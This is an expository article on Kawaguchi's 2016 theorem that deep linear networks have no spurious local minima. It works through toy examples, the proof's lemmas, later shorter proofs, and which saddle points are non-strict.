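# Local minima and saddle points of deep linear networks: Kawaguchi's 2016 results and the success of gradient descent

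## Deep linear networks, critical points and gradient descent

A deep linear network is a neural network in which each layer only multiplies its input by a matrix. Such networks have little practical use because a single matrix can compute the same function. Theorists study them because training them raises some of the same difficulties as training useful networks, but can be analyzed exactly. In *Deep Learning without Poor Local Minima*, Kenji Kawaguchi (2016) proved that every local minimum of a deep linear network's squared training error is a global minimum, so if no small change to the weights reduces the error, no other weights do better. He also proved that networks with three or more matrices have some unusually flat saddle points, which are critical points that are neither minima nor maxima, and ordinary training methods may have difficulty escaping them.

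### Networks, loss and gradient descent

An ordinary neural network passes its input through a series of layers. Each layer multiplies the numbers it receives by a matrix of adjustable numbers, the weights, and then applies a nonlinear activation function, such as the rectifier, which replaces negative numbers with zero. The layers between input and output are hidden layers, and the width of a layer is the number of values it holds. A deep linear network leaves out the activation functions. If the columns of a matrix X hold the training inputs, the network's output is

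W_N ⋯ W_2 W_1 X.

The depth N of a network is its number of weight matrices, so the network has N − 1 hidden layers. The product W_N⋯W_1, called the end-to-end matrix, is the linear map that the network computes. Its rank (the number of independent directions in its output) cannot exceed the bottleneck width p, which is the width of the narrowest hidden layer.

Training adjusts the weights until the outputs come close to a matrix of targets, Y. The squared loss measures the mismatch:

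L = ½ ‖W_N⋯W_1X − Y‖²,

which is half the sum of the squared errors over all outputs and all training examples. The loss surface is L as a function of all the weights, with the loss as height.

Gradient descent starts from initial weights, usually random, and repeatedly replaces each weight w with w − η ∂L/∂w, where η is the step size. The partial derivatives together form the gradient, which points in the direction of steepest increase, so a small enough step against it lowers the loss. Large networks are usually trained with stochastic gradient descent, which estimates the gradient from a few examples at a time. Theorists often prefer gradient flow, the limit of infinitely small steps, because it turns the procedure into a differential equation.

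For a deep linear network the gradient with respect to the matrix W_j is

(W_N⋯W_{j+1})ᵀ (W_N⋯W_1X − Y) Xᵀ (W_{j−1}⋯W_1)ᵀ.

The gradient with respect to W_j contains the error multiplied by every other weight matrix. If those matrices are small, gradient descent barely changes W_j, even when the error is large. If two of the weight matrices are zero, every gradient is zero and gradient descent leaves all the weights unchanged.

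### Minima, saddles and the Hessian

A critical point is a setting of the weights at which the gradient is zero. It is a global minimum if no other setting has a lower loss, a local minimum if no nearby setting has a lower loss, and a local maximum if no nearby setting has a higher loss. A local minimum is called spurious (or "bad" or "poor" in many papers) if its loss is higher than that of the global minimum. Any other critical point is a saddle point, which has settings with both lower and higher loss arbitrarily close to it, like a mountain pass.

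The second derivatives of the loss usually determine a critical point's type. The Hessian, H, is the matrix of these derivatives, and a small displacement δ from a critical point changes the loss by about ½δᵀHδ. The eigenvectors of H are perpendicular directions in weight space, and each eigenvalue is the curvature along its direction. If all the eigenvalues are positive, the loss rises in every direction and the point is a local minimum. If H has both positive and negative eigenvalues, the point is a saddle.

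If the Hessian at a critical point has zero eigenvalues and no negative ones, it doesn't show whether the point is a local minimum. Wendin and Altafini (2025), in *Gradient Flow Equations for Deep Linear Neural Networks*, give the example x⁴/4, whose second derivative is zero at its global minimum, x = 0. The second derivative of x³ is also zero there, but x = 0 is not a minimum because x³ is negative to its left. The distinction between strict and non-strict saddles therefore matters for deep linear networks. At a strict saddle, the Hessian has at least one negative eigenvalue. At a non-strict saddle, which Kawaguchi calls "bad", it has none, so only third or higher derivatives can reveal a direction of descent.

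A function is convex if its graph never rises above the straight line segment between any two of its points. Convex functions have no spurious local minima, so this analysis would be unnecessary if the loss were convex. Ordinary linear regression, which fits a single matrix to the data under squared loss, has a convex loss. When the inputs span the input space, it also has a unique solution, given by a standard formula.

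### Why study a network that only computes linear maps?

Training a deep linear network adjusts its weight matrices separately, and the loss is not convex in those matrices, even though the network computes only a linear function. Infinitely many settings of the weights also give the same end-to-end matrix, since one can multiply W_1 by any invertible matrix and undo the change in W_2. Baldi and Hornik (1989), in *Neural Networks and Principal Component Analysis*, listed the two usual reasons for finding linear units uninteresting, which are that they compute only linear functions and that multiplying out the weights collapses several layers into one. Both points are true of what the network computes, but they don't describe how the loss depends on the separate matrices.

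Wendin and Altafini point out that deep linear networks, like practical ones, have a non-convex loss, redundant weights and nonlinear training dynamics. Andrew Saxe, James McClelland and Surya Ganguli found in 2014 that the loss of a deep linear network can plateau for a long time and then drop abruptly, much as it does in nonlinear networks. The linear model cannot reproduce any difficulty that comes from the activation functions.

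### Two weights, then three

Lejay, Lenotre and Toubra (2026), in *On the Loss Landscape of the Linear Neural Network*, begin with the smallest possible case. Take two weight matrices of size one by one, v and w, with a single input of 1 and a target of 1. The loss is

L(v, w) = ½(1 − vw)².

The loss is zero wherever vw = 1, which is a hyperbola with one branch where both weights are positive and another where both are negative. The loss is not convex, because it is zero at (1, 1) and (−1, −1) but ½ at their midpoint, the origin.

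The loss ½(1 − vw)² has partial derivatives −(1 − vw)w and −(1 − vw)v, which both vanish only at the origin and on the hyperbola vw = 1. The origin is a saddle because, for small nonzero ε, the loss is ½(1 − ε²)² at (ε, ε), slightly below its value of ½ at the origin, and ½(1 + ε²)² at (ε, −ε), slightly above. The Hessian at the origin has zeros on the diagonal and −1 off the diagonal, so its eigenvalues are −1 along (1, 1) and +1 along (1, −1). The negative eigenvalue makes the saddle strict. Every point on the hyperbola is a global minimum, where the Hessian has eigenvalues v² + w² and 0, with the zero eigenvalue in the direction along the curve.

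One step of gradient descent in this example adds ηw(1 − vw) to v and ηv(1 − vw) to w. From (0.1, 0.1) with η = 0.1, both weights grow by about 10% at the first step and keep growing until their product approaches 1. From (0.1, −0.1), both weights shrink toward zero, so gradient descent converges to the saddle at the origin. Under gradient flow, v² − w² is constant, so each path stays on a fixed curve, and only paths that begin on the line v = −w lead to the origin.

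Now add a third weight, u, so that the network has depth three:

L(u, v, w) = ½(1 − uvw)² = ½ − uvw + ½u²v²w².

The origin is again a critical point with loss ½. But the lowest-order term after the constant is a product of three weights, and each second derivative of that product is either zero or one of the weights, so all nine entries of the Hessian are zero at the origin. Lecture slides from National Taiwan University include the same calculation. The origin is still a saddle, since the loss at (ε, ε, ε) is ½(1 − ε³)², which is below ½ for small positive ε and above ½ for small negative ε. Because the Hessian there is zero, the saddle is non-strict.

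In practice, gradient descent moves more slowly near the origin in the network with three weights than in the network with two. When every weight equals 0.01, each component of the gradient has a magnitude of about 0.01 with two weights and about 0.0001 with three. Each additional matrix makes the neighborhood of the origin flatter.

### The 1989 theorem and the conjecture

It is much harder to determine whether larger networks resemble these toy cases, but Baldi and Hornik did so for linear networks with two weight matrices. They wrote that, by the late 1980s, numerous simulations had persuaded several researchers that local minima were not a serious problem for gradient descent on neural networks, but nobody had an analytical result to support this belief. Baldi and Hornik provided one for linear networks with n inputs, n outputs and a hidden layer of p ≤ n units.

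Their theorem describes every critical point. It assumes that the covariance matrix of the outputs fitted by ordinary linear regression has n distinct positive eigenvalues, λ_1 > λ_2 > … > λ_n. At a critical point where both weight matrices have full rank p, the end-to-end matrix is the regression solution followed by a projection onto the span of p of the n eigenvectors. The sum of squared errors is that of a network that always outputs zero, minus the sum of the corresponding p eigenvalues. With n = 3, p = 1 and eigenvalues 5, 3 and 1, the hidden unit can capture any one of three directions, reducing the error by 5, 3 or 1. Choosing the direction with eigenvalue 5 gives a global minimum. The other two choices give saddle points, and all critical points where the weight matrices have lower rank are also saddle points.

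Saddles are therefore very common. For a network with 100 inputs, 100 outputs and 10 hidden units, there are about 17 trillion ways to choose 10 eigenvectors, and all but one give saddles. When the targets equal the inputs, the best choice amounts to principal component analysis, which finds the directions in which the data vary most. The assumptions are mild, and Baldi and Hornik noted that random matrices satisfy them with probability one.

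They wrote only one sentence about deeper networks, saying that their results "hold true in the case of linear networks with several hidden layers". They gave no proof, and the claim later became known as a conjecture. In *Linear Learning*, Baldi sketched an argument for it. Cutting the deep network at its narrowest layer and multiplying the matrices on each side gives two matrices, A and B. The deep network can produce exactly the same pairs of matrices as a two-matrix network with the same bottleneck width. Baldi concluded that the local minima of the two networks must correspond, so the deep network has no spurious local minima because the two-matrix network has none.

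Kawaguchi showed that two parameterizations can reach the same outputs and still have different local minima. The function 2w² + w³, which Kawaguchi wrote as a product of three matrices with tied entries, takes every real value as w varies, and so does the variable a. But 2w² + w³ has a local minimum at w = 0 that is not global (at w = −3 the value is −9), while a has no minimum. Similarly, in the scalar networks above, collapsing u and v into one weight changes the origin from a non-strict saddle to a strict one. Baldi had seen part of this difficulty, warning that a saddle of the collapsed network need not be a saddle of the deep one.

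In 2012 Baldi and Zhiqin Lu proved the easier half of the conjecture, that the loss is convex in each matrix when the others stay fixed. The half about local minima remained open.

### The puzzle in 2015

Training even a very small neural network is NP-hard in the worst case. According to Kawaguchi, such worries did much to shrink the field, as researchers turned to models that needed only convex optimization. Yet by then practitioners were routinely training large networks. In 2014, *Qualitatively Characterizing Neural Network Optimization Problems* observed that the networks commonly trained successfully even though theory offered few guarantees for the popular algorithms. In November 2026, Lejay and colleagues still described rigorous convergence guarantees as limited to idealized regimes or restrictive hypotheses.

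In an influential 2014 paper, *Identifying and attacking the saddle point problem in high-dimensional non-convex optimization*, Dauphin, Gulcehre and colleagues argued that when the number of weights is large, saddle points slow training far more than the local minima researchers had worried about. The intuition is that a local minimum needs the loss to curve upward in every direction, which becomes less likely as the number of weights grows. If the signs of the Hessian's eigenvalues were independent coin flips, a critical point with 10 weights would be a local minimum once in 1,024 cases, and one with 100 weights about once in 10³⁰.

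The argument rests on a result from statistical physics, because the signs of actual Hessian eigenvalues are not independent like coin flips. Alan Bray and David Dean showed in 2007 that for random Gaussian functions of many variables, the height of a critical point and its index (the fraction of its Hessian eigenvalues that are negative) tend to increase together. High critical points almost always have many downward directions. Critical points with no downward directions lie close to the height of the global minimum, and exceptions become exponentially rare as the number of variables grows. If neural networks behave the same way, a spurious local minimum is seldom much worse than the global one.

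On this view, apparent local minima may often be plateaus around saddles. Near a saddle, gradient descent moves in the right direction along each eigenvector of the Hessian, but its step size is proportional to the eigenvalue's magnitude, so it is slow where the curvature is small. Newton's method corrects this by dividing each step by the eigenvalue, but a negative eigenvalue reverses the step and moves the method toward the saddle. Dauphin and colleagues proposed dividing by the eigenvalue's absolute value instead.

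The weak step is the move from random functions to networks, because a network's architecture and data give its loss a definite structure rather than a random one. Dauphin and colleagues cited the Baldi–Hornik theorem as an exact case that agreed with the prediction, and reported supporting measurements on small networks. In 2015, Anna Choromanska and co-authors tried to derive the random-function picture from a simplified nonlinear network. *Local minima in training of neural networks* (2016) still called the idea "an appealing conjecture".

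In deeper networks, counting the Hessian's negative eigenvalues can fail to distinguish a saddle from a minimum. Dauphin and colleagues analyzed the motion near saddles whose Hessian has no zero eigenvalues, but in the network with three scalar weights, every Hessian eigenvalue at the origin is zero. The origin therefore has index 0, the same as a minimum, although its loss is ½ and the global minimum is 0.

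## The 2016 theorem and its proof

Kawaguchi settled the question for deep linear networks without treating the loss as a random function. The theorem holds for any depth and any layer widths, under mild conditions on the training data.

### The theorem

Let d_x be the number of inputs and d_y the number of outputs. If XXᵀ is invertible, ordinary linear regression has the unique solution

W* = YXᵀ(XXᵀ)⁻¹.

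The theorem also uses the matrix

Σ = YXᵀ(XXᵀ)⁻¹XYᵀ,

which equals W*X multiplied by its own transpose. The eigenvectors of Σ are perpendicular directions in the output space. Each eigenvalue is the sum, over the training examples, of the squared regression prediction along its eigenvector. A large eigenvalue therefore marks a direction in which the inputs account for much of the output.

Kawaguchi assumed that XXᵀ and XYᵀ have full rank, that d_y is at most d_x, and that Σ has d_y distinct eigenvalues. The rank conditions mean that the inputs span the input space and that (for centered data) no combination of the outputs is uncorrelated with every input. Under these assumptions the squared loss of a linear network of any depth N ≥ 2 has four properties:

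- (i) It is neither convex nor concave.
- (ii) It has no spurious local minima.
- (iii) Apart from the global minima, all its critical points are saddle points.
- (iv) At any saddle point where the product W_{N−1}⋯W_2 has rank p, the bottleneck width, the Hessian has at least one negative eigenvalue.

Kawaguchi dropped Baldi and Hornik's restrictions on the layer widths, so the theorem is more general than their conjecture.

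Part (iv) implies that every saddle is strict when there are two weight matrices, because the product W_{N−1}⋯W_2 then has no factors and counts as the identity matrix, whose rank is p. With three or more weight matrices, some saddles are non-strict. The simplest is the point where all the weights are zero. The Hessian vanishes there, as it does with three scalar weights, because changing any two matrices leaves another at zero. The loss at this point is ½‖Y‖², which is above the global minimum, so the point is a saddle.

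Kawaguchi's proof of the corollary sets every matrix except W_N to zero and lets W_N take any value. This gives a zero Hessian when there are at least four matrices, but with three matrices, W_3 must also be zero. For example, in the scalar network with loss ½(1 − uvw)², setting u = 1 leaves ½(1 − vw)², which has a strict saddle at v = w = 0. The corollary still holds because the all-zero point is enough to prove it.

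Part (ii) implies that all local minima have the same loss for a given architecture and training set. A narrower network trained on the same data can have a higher minimum loss. The theorem covers only linear networks with squared loss, though Kawaguchi also stated a version for nonlinear networks under assumptions that make the average network linear. Saddle points can have many different losses, and the theorem does not guarantee that gradient descent reaches a minimum.

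Under Kawaguchi's assumptions, every local minimum attains the lowest possible loss, and only one end-to-end matrix achieves that loss. The local minima therefore all compute the same function and differ only in how they split that matrix into factors.

### A two-by-two example

Take two inputs and two outputs, with X equal to the identity matrix and Y = diag(3, 1), the diagonal matrix with entries 3 and 1. The loss is ½‖W − Y‖², where W is the end-to-end matrix. The regression solution W* is Y, and Σ = diag(9, 1), so its eigenvectors lie along the coordinate axes and all the assumptions hold.

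As in Baldi and Hornik's theorem for two matrices, W at every critical point is the regression solution projected onto the span of some eigenvectors of Σ. A projection onto the first axis keeps the entry 3 and replaces the entry 1 with zero, giving diag(3, 0). In general, the loss at a critical point is

½‖Y‖² − ½(sum of the eigenvalues kept),

a formula that Lejay and colleagues also prove when eigenvalues repeat. Here ½‖Y‖² = 5, so keeping the eigenvalue 9 gives 5 − 4.5 = 0.5. There are four possible choices:

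| Eigenvalues kept | End-to-end matrix | Loss | Hidden width one | Hidden width two |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 5 | Saddle | Saddle |
| 1 | diag(0, 1) | 4.5 | Saddle | Saddle |
| 9 | diag(3, 0) | 0.5 | Global minimum | Saddle |
| 9 and 1 | diag(3, 1) | 0 | Out of reach | Global minimum |

With hidden width two, a network at diag(3, 0) can lower its loss by starting to use its second hidden unit. Suppose W_1 and W_2 both equal diag(√3, 0). Changing the lower right entry of each to ε makes the product diag(3, ε²) and the loss ½(1 − ε²)², which is below 0.5 for small nonzero ε. With hidden width one, the end-to-end matrix W has rank at most one, so the network's outputs all lie along some unit vector u. For a given u, the lowest possible loss is 5 − ½uᵀΣu, reached at W = uuᵀY. Since uᵀΣu is at most 9, no network of width one has a loss below 0.5.

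The point diag(0, 1) is a saddle even with hidden width one, because the network has kept the wrong eigenvector and can rotate toward the better one. Let u = (sin θ, cos θ), and set W_2 = u (as a column) and W_1 = uᵀY = (3 sin θ, cos θ). At θ = 0 the end-to-end matrix is diag(0, 1), and at θ = 90° it is diag(3, 0). In between, the loss is

4.5 − 4 sin²θ,

so it starts to fall as soon as θ leaves zero. Scaling W_1 up by a small factor instead raises the loss.

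Wendin and Altafini describe critical values such as these by which singular values the network has learned. A singular value of a matrix measures how much the matrix stretches one of a set of perpendicular directions. The singular values of Y are 3 and 1, the square roots of the eigenvalues of Σ. A network with loss 0.5 has learned the 3 but not the 1.

Adding layers of width two or more does not change this list of critical values. Lejay and colleagues show that if a network is wide enough to produce a given end-to-end matrix, that matrix occurs at some critical point of the network exactly when it is a critical point of the loss among matrices of the same rank. But the end-to-end matrix alone does not determine whether the weights form a critical point. If W_1 = 0 and W_2 is the identity, then W = 0 and the loss is 5, but the gradient with respect to W_1 is −Y, so this is not a critical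 point.

### What a zero gradient implies

The proof begins by deriving this projection rule from the gradient. Let

G = (WX − Y)Xᵀ.

This would be the gradient of the loss if training could adjust the end-to-end matrix W directly. The loss is convex in W, so G = 0 only when W = W*, and then no network can do better. But training adjusts the factors of W, and their gradients all vanish when

(W_N⋯W_{j+1})ᵀ G (W_{j−1}⋯W_1)ᵀ = 0 for every j.

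This is Kawaguchi's Lemma 4.1. It can hold even if G is not zero. At the saddle diag(3, 0) with hidden width two, G = diag(0, −1), but both weight matrices are zero in the second coordinate, so multiplying G by either of them gives zero.

Now let C = W_N⋯W_2, the product of all the matrices after W_1. With C held fixed, choosing W_1 is an ordinary least-squares problem. Setting its gradient to zero gives CᵀG = 0, and solving for W gives Lemma 4.2:

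W = PW*,

where P is the orthogonal projection onto the column space of C, the set of outputs that C can produce.

The condition on the last matrix, W_N, determines which projections are possible. It is G(W_{N−1}⋯W_1)ᵀ = 0, and multiplying on the right by W_Nᵀ gives GWᵀ = 0. Substituting W = PW* turns this into

PΣP = ΣP.

The left side is symmetric, so ΣP is symmetric too, which means ΣP = PΣ. When the eigenvalues of Σ are distinct, a projection that commutes with Σ either leaves each eigenvector of Σ unchanged or sends it to zero. Kawaguchi took this step from Baldi and Hornik's proof for two matrices.

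### What the Hessian adds

At a local minimum the Hessian is positive semidefinite, meaning it has no negative eigenvalues. In Lemma 4.4, Kawaguchi derives a condition on the weight matrices from this property. The published proof uses block matrices, but one can also prove the lemma by changing two weight matrices at once.

Change W_1 by a matrix D_1 that C sends to zero, so that CD_1 = 0. On its own this has no effect on the output. Then also change a later matrix W_k by D_k. Write A = W_N⋯W_{k+1} for the matrices after W_k and B = W_{k−1}⋯W_2 for those between W_1 and W_k, counting an empty product as the identity. To second order, the loss changes by

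½‖A D_k B W_1 X‖² + ⟨G, A D_k B D_1⟩,

where ⟨ , ⟩ multiplies corresponding entries of two matrices and adds up the results. The squared term does not depend on D_1, while the other term grows in proportion to D_1 and changes sign with it. If that term is ever nonzero, a large enough D_1 of the right sign makes the total negative, and the Hessian has a negative eigenvalue.

Therefore, if the Hessian is positive semidefinite, then for each k from 2 to N, either AᵀG = 0 or B maps to zero every vector that C maps to zero. So if AᵀG is not zero, the rank of B is at most the rank of C.

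When the network has two matrices, A and B are both the identity, and the condition requires that either G = 0 or W_2 sends no nonzero vector to zero. Neither holds at the saddle diag(3, 0) with hidden width two, and taking D_1 = D_2 = diag(0, 1) gives ⟨G, D_2D_1⟩ = −1. This is the same descent direction that the two entries ε give in the example.

Lemma 4.6 adds that if the Hessian is positive semidefinite at a critical point, then either G = 0 or the projection P keeps the eigenvectors with the largest eigenvalues. Kawaguchi's algebra reduces the Hessian condition to the requirement that every eigenvalue kept is at least as large as every eigenvalue left out. Rotation gives the same inequality. Suppose that P keeps an eigenvector with eigenvalue λ_i and leaves out one with a larger eigenvalue λ_j. Rotating the columns of W_N by an angle θ from the kept eigenvector toward the other, and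 refitting W_1, changes the loss by

−½(λ_j − λ_i) sin²θ.

Its second derivative at θ = 0 is negative, so the Hessian has a negative eigenvalue. In the example above, where λ_j = 9 and λ_i = 1, the change is −4 sin²θ.

### The three rank cases

Kawaguchi proved part (ii) by dividing the possible local minima according to the rank of M = W_{N−1}⋯W_2, the product of all the matrices except the first and last. This rank is at most p.

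Suppose first that M has rank p and that the number of outputs d_y is at most p. By Lemma 4.4 with k = N, either G = 0 or C has rank at least p. If G = 0, the point is a global minimum. This is the only possibility when d_y < p, because C has only d_y rows and so cannot have rank p. If d_y = p and C has rank p, its columns span the output space, so P is the identity and W = W*, and the point is again a global minimum.

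If M has rank p but the network has more than p outputs, the bottleneck may prevent the network from computing W*. By Lemma 4.4, C must again have rank p unless G = 0. The network then keeps the p eigenvectors with the largest eigenvalues, by Lemma 4.6. No matrix of rank p or less has a lower loss, so this is also a global minimum.

So far the argument has used only the gradient and the Hessian. When M has rank p, any critical point with a positive semidefinite Hessian is a global minimum, so the Hessian at any saddle point must have a negative eigenvalue, which proves part (iv).

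The remaining case, where M has rank below p, needs a different argument. With three or more matrices, the all-zero point is a saddle, but it meets both necessary conditions for a local minimum because its gradient is zero and its Hessian, also zero, is positive semidefinite. The gradient and Hessian at such a point are therefore not enough to rule it out as a local minimum, and a proof has to use higher derivatives or the loss at nearby points.

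Kawaguchi looked at nearby points with the same loss. For example, a scalar network with loss ½(1 − uvw)² has a critical point at the origin. Changing v and w from 0 to ε leaves the loss at ½ because u is still zero. But the derivative with respect to u is now −ε², so a small increase in u lowers the loss. Since ε can be as small as we like, points with lower loss exist arbitrarily close to the origin, and the origin is not a local minimum.

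For general matrices, suppose a local minimum has a matrix M of rank below p, and let q be the smaller of p and d_y. If C has rank q or more, the point is a global minimum by the earlier arguments. Otherwise, C sends some nonzero vectors to zero. Adding to W_1 a small matrix whose columns are such vectors leaves CW_1, and hence the loss, unchanged. Kawaguchi showed that one can choose this small matrix so that the new W_1 has rank at least q.

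The new point is still a local minimum. If no point within some distance of the original has a lower loss, then no point within half that distance of the new one does either, provided the move was short enough. The Hessian conditions therefore apply there too.

The proof now repeats this step for W_2, W_3 and so on:

1. By the time it reaches W_k, the product W_{k−1}⋯W_1 has rank at least q, so B does too.
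2. The rank of B is then greater than the rank of C, and Lemma 4.4 requires AᵀG = 0.
3. If k is less than N, this condition and the full rank of XYᵀ imply that A has the same rank as C. There are then nonzero vectors that A sends to zero.
4. Adding a small matrix built from those vectors to W_k raises the rank of W_k⋯W_1 to at least q. It changes neither C nor the loss.

At the last matrix, A is the identity, so AᵀG = 0 means that G = 0. The end-to-end matrix is therefore W*, and the perturbed point is a global minimum. The original point has the same loss, so it is also a global minimum. The perturbations raise the rank of the partial products leading up to the end-to-end matrix, but not the rank of the end-to-end matrix.

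Parts (i) and (iii) are easier. Reversing the signs of both W_1 and W_2 leaves the loss unchanged. Halfway between a global minimum and its sign-reversed copy, both matrices are zero and the loss is ½‖Y‖², which is higher than at either end, so the loss is not convex. It is not concave either, because when C is not zero, the loss curves upward in some direction as W_1 alone varies.

The last step in part (iii) is to rule out local maxima, and Lejay and colleagues give a short argument. If the end-to-end matrix W is not zero, multiplying every weight by λ multiplies W by λᴺ. The loss is a quadratic function of λᴺ that curves upward, so it cannot have a maximum at λ = 1. If W is zero, arbitrarily small changes to the weights can produce both a small nonzero end-to-end matrix and its negative, and at least one of them raises the loss.

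### Shorter proofs

The proof's length caused difficulty from the start. One reviewer for NeurIPS, the conference that published the paper, did not follow the sketch for part (ii), and another called the full proofs "a bit of a slog". That second reviewer proposed building a path of non-increasing loss from any setting of the weights to a global minimum.

To construct the path, one first writes each weight matrix as a rotation, a scaling and another rotation. One then moves the rotations and scalings along the chain, keeping the product of the weight matrices fixed, until the middle matrices have a simple standard form. Finally, one adjusts what remains to reach the global minimum. The reviewer wrote that, if correct, this is "a much simpler proof" of parts (i) and (ii). The reviewer expected it to extend to part (iii) but was unsure about part (iv).

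The path as sketched does not prove part (ii), because the loss stays constant along its first stretch. Consider a function that is zero for x ≤ 0 and −x² for x > 0. Moving right from x = −1 never increases the function and eventually decreases it, but x = −1 is still a local minimum because the function is flat around it. To rule out a local minimum, the proof must find points with lower loss arbitrarily close to the starting point. The reviewer suggested changing the singular values immediately, which would meet this requirement, but did not work out the details.

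In *Depth Creates No Bad Local Minima*, Lu and Kawaguchi (2017) compared the deep network with a single matrix R whose rank cannot exceed the width of the network's narrowest layer. They assumed that X and Y have full row rank but did not need distinct eigenvalues. They proved that a local minimum of the deep network gives a local minimum of the single-matrix problem, and that the single-matrix problem has no spurious local minima.

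The second part uses the same rotation as the two-by-two example. *An Essay on Optimization Mystery of Deep Learning* (2019) outlines the proof of the first part, which perturbs a local minimum until it has full rank while keeping it a local minimum. With all the weight matrices but one fixed, finding the best value for the remaining matrix is a least-squares problem, often with many solutions. Lu and Kawaguchi move that matrix slightly toward a solution of full rank, which leaves the loss unchanged. Once the end-to-end matrix has the largest rank the network allows, every nearby matrix of permitted rank is a product of nearby weights. A better matrix close to R would then give better weights close to the original ones. Baldi's informal argument for collapsing the layers lacked this link between nearby matrices and nearby weights.

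The perturbation step requires slightly more than full row rank of X and Y. For example, suppose a network has two scalar weights and two training examples, with X = (1, 0) and Y = (0, 1). Both have full row rank, but the input is zero wherever the target is nonzero. The best end-to-end weight is therefore zero, and any change that makes both weights nonzero raises the loss above its minimum. The theorem still holds in this example, and a later proof covers such data.

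That proof comes from Zhang's *Depth creates no more spurious local minima* (2019) and needs no assumptions about the data. Zhang cuts the network at its narrowest layer, as Baldi had, and multiplies the matrices on each side to get a two-matrix network with factors A and B. (If the narrowest layer is the input or the output, a theorem in *Deep Linear Networks with Arbitrary Loss* (2017) rules out spurious local minima.) The key lemma is that at any local minimum, either G = 0 or both A and B have rank p.

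To prove it, suppose that A has a lower rank. The later layers then map some nonzero vectors to zero, and one can use these vectors to alter the matrices inside B without changing the output. Each small alteration gives another local minimum with the same A and G but a different B. Zhang uses the earlier theorem to show that all these minima satisfy GBᵀ = 0. If G were not zero, one could choose the alterations so that some row of B violated this equation. Hence G = 0, and the point is a global minimum.

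When A and B have rank p, changing W_N alone can produce any small change to A, and changing W_1 alone can produce any small change to B. A local minimum of the deep network is therefore a local minimum of the two-matrix network. An earlier result for two matrices, which also makes no assumption about the data, completes the proof for squared loss. The reduction works for any differentiable convex loss. It covers local minima but not saddles, so it replaces part (ii) of Kawaguchi's theorem but not part (iv).

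### The valley floor and the 2026 experiments

In November 2026, Lejay and colleagues gave a geometric proof that assumes only that the input data have full rank. Kawaguchi's proof and Lu and Kawaguchi's both made stronger assumptions, though Zhang's had needed none. Lejay and colleagues call their main object the critical thalweg, after the geographers' word for the line along the bottom of a valley. It is the set of end-to-end matrices PW* for every orthogonal projection P whose rank the network allows, whether or not P commutes with Σ. Applying an additional matrix to the inputs cannot improve any of these matrices.

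The critical thalweg contains every critical end-to-end matrix and paths between them. For hidden width one and Y = diag(3, 1), the matrices uuᵀY form one such path, along which the loss falls from 4.5 to 0.5. To reach a matrix of higher rank, Lejay and colleagues gradually add a missing eigenvector, just as diag(3, t²) goes from diag(3, 0) to diag(3, 1) as t increases from 0 to 1. They conclude that every saddle is connected to a global minimum by a path along which the loss decreases.

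The last step of their proof, from paths of matrices to paths of weights, is very short. They show that each critical end-to-end matrix comes from at least one critical setting of the weights, but the theorem requires a descending path from every such setting, and a path of matrices does not automatically provide one. Kawaguchi's example 2w² + w³ shows that a change of parameters can create a local minimum. Zhang proves independently that there are no spurious local minima, so only this geometric argument is in doubt.

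Lejay and colleagues also ran gradient descent on networks with two weight matrices, 300 inputs, 200 hidden units and 250 outputs. They drew the input data from uniform, normal, Poisson or gamma distributions and made the targets by adding a little noise to the inputs. Each run lasted 2,000 steps, and they averaged their measurements over the last 20 steps and over 50 repetitions.

One of their tests compares the relative size of the network's predictions, ρ = ‖WX‖/‖Y‖, with the angle φ between the predictions WX and the targets Y, treating both as long vectors. On the critical thalweg, ρ = cos φ. For diag(3, 0) in the two-by-two example, both are 3/√10, or about 0.95. In the experiments, the average values of ρ and cos φ agreed to two decimal places for all four distributions, at 0.95, 0.88, 0.94 and 0.94. The measured projections also had nearly the full rank the hidden layer allowed.

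Gradient descent thus came close to the critical thalweg, and the loss kept falling along it, though more slowly. The average gradient norms for the two matrices were still between 20 and 50, so the runs had not reached any critical point. Lejay and colleagues report that no run reached a critical point other than a minimum, but the large gradients support only the narrower claim that no run had stalled at a saddle by step 2,000. Networks with two matrices also have only strict saddles under Kawaguchi's assumptions, so the experiments did not test the non-strict saddles that appear at depth three.

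## Which saddle points are non-strict

By part (iv) of the 2016 theorem, a saddle is strict if the middle product W_{N−1}⋯W_2 has rank p, so at every non-strict saddle the middle product has rank below p. A saddle with a middle product of lower rank can still be strict, and Kawaguchi's family of examples contains such points when the network has three matrices. Rank below p is therefore necessary but not sufficient for a saddle to be non-strict, although Kawaguchi wrote of the bad saddles that "we know exactly when this can happen".

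### The example in Kawaguchi's appendix

The family consists of all points where W_1, …, W_{N−1} are zero and W_N is arbitrary. According to the appendix, the Hessian at these points is "simply a zero matrix" for every N ≥ 3.

To check this, change each matrix W_i by a small matrix D_i and collect the second-order terms. At a critical point the loss changes by

½‖Σ_i W_N⋯W_{i+1} D_i W_{i−1}⋯W_1 X‖² + Σ_{i>j} ⟨G, W_N⋯W_{i+1} D_i W_{i−1}⋯W_{j+1} D_j W_{j−1}⋯W_1⟩,

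where G = (WX − Y)Xᵀ as before. Each term of the first sum replaces one weight matrix, and each term of the second replaces two.

In Kawaguchi's family, N − 1 of the matrices are zero. Replacing one matrix leaves at least N − 2 zero factors in the product, so the first sum is zero for N ≥ 3. Replacing two matrices leaves at least N − 3 zero factors, so the second sum is zero for N ≥ 4. The Hessian is therefore zero when there are four or more matrices, as the appendix states.

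With three matrices, replacing W_1 and W_2 removes both zero factors. Since W = 0 and G = −YXᵀ, the second-order change is

−⟨YXᵀ, W_3D_2D_1⟩.

If W_3 is not zero, some choice of D_1 and D_2 makes this term nonzero, because YXᵀ has full rank. Reversing the sign of D_1 then reverses the sign of the term, so the Hessian has a negative eigenvalue and the saddle is strict.

In the scalar network with weights (w_1, w_2, w_3) = (0, 0, c), the only nonzero second derivative is the mixed derivative with respect to w_1 and w_2, which equals −c, so the Hessian's eigenvalues are c, −c and 0. Kawaguchi's general formula for the Hessian, Lemma 4.3, contains the same term, because in the block for W_1 and W_2 the product of the matrices between W_1 and W_2 is empty and therefore equals the identity rather than zero.

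The saddle at (0, 0, c) is strict, even though the middle product w_2 = 0 has rank 0, which is less than p = 1. A saddle can therefore be strict without satisfying the rank condition.

### A complete test

Achour, Malgouyres and Gerchinovitz (2024), in *The Loss Landscape of Deep Linear Neural Networks*, gave a condition that determines whether any given saddle point is strict. They make the same assumptions about the data as Kawaguchi and none about the widths of the hidden layers. The condition depends only on which eigenvectors the network has learned and the ranks of some partial products of its weight matrices.

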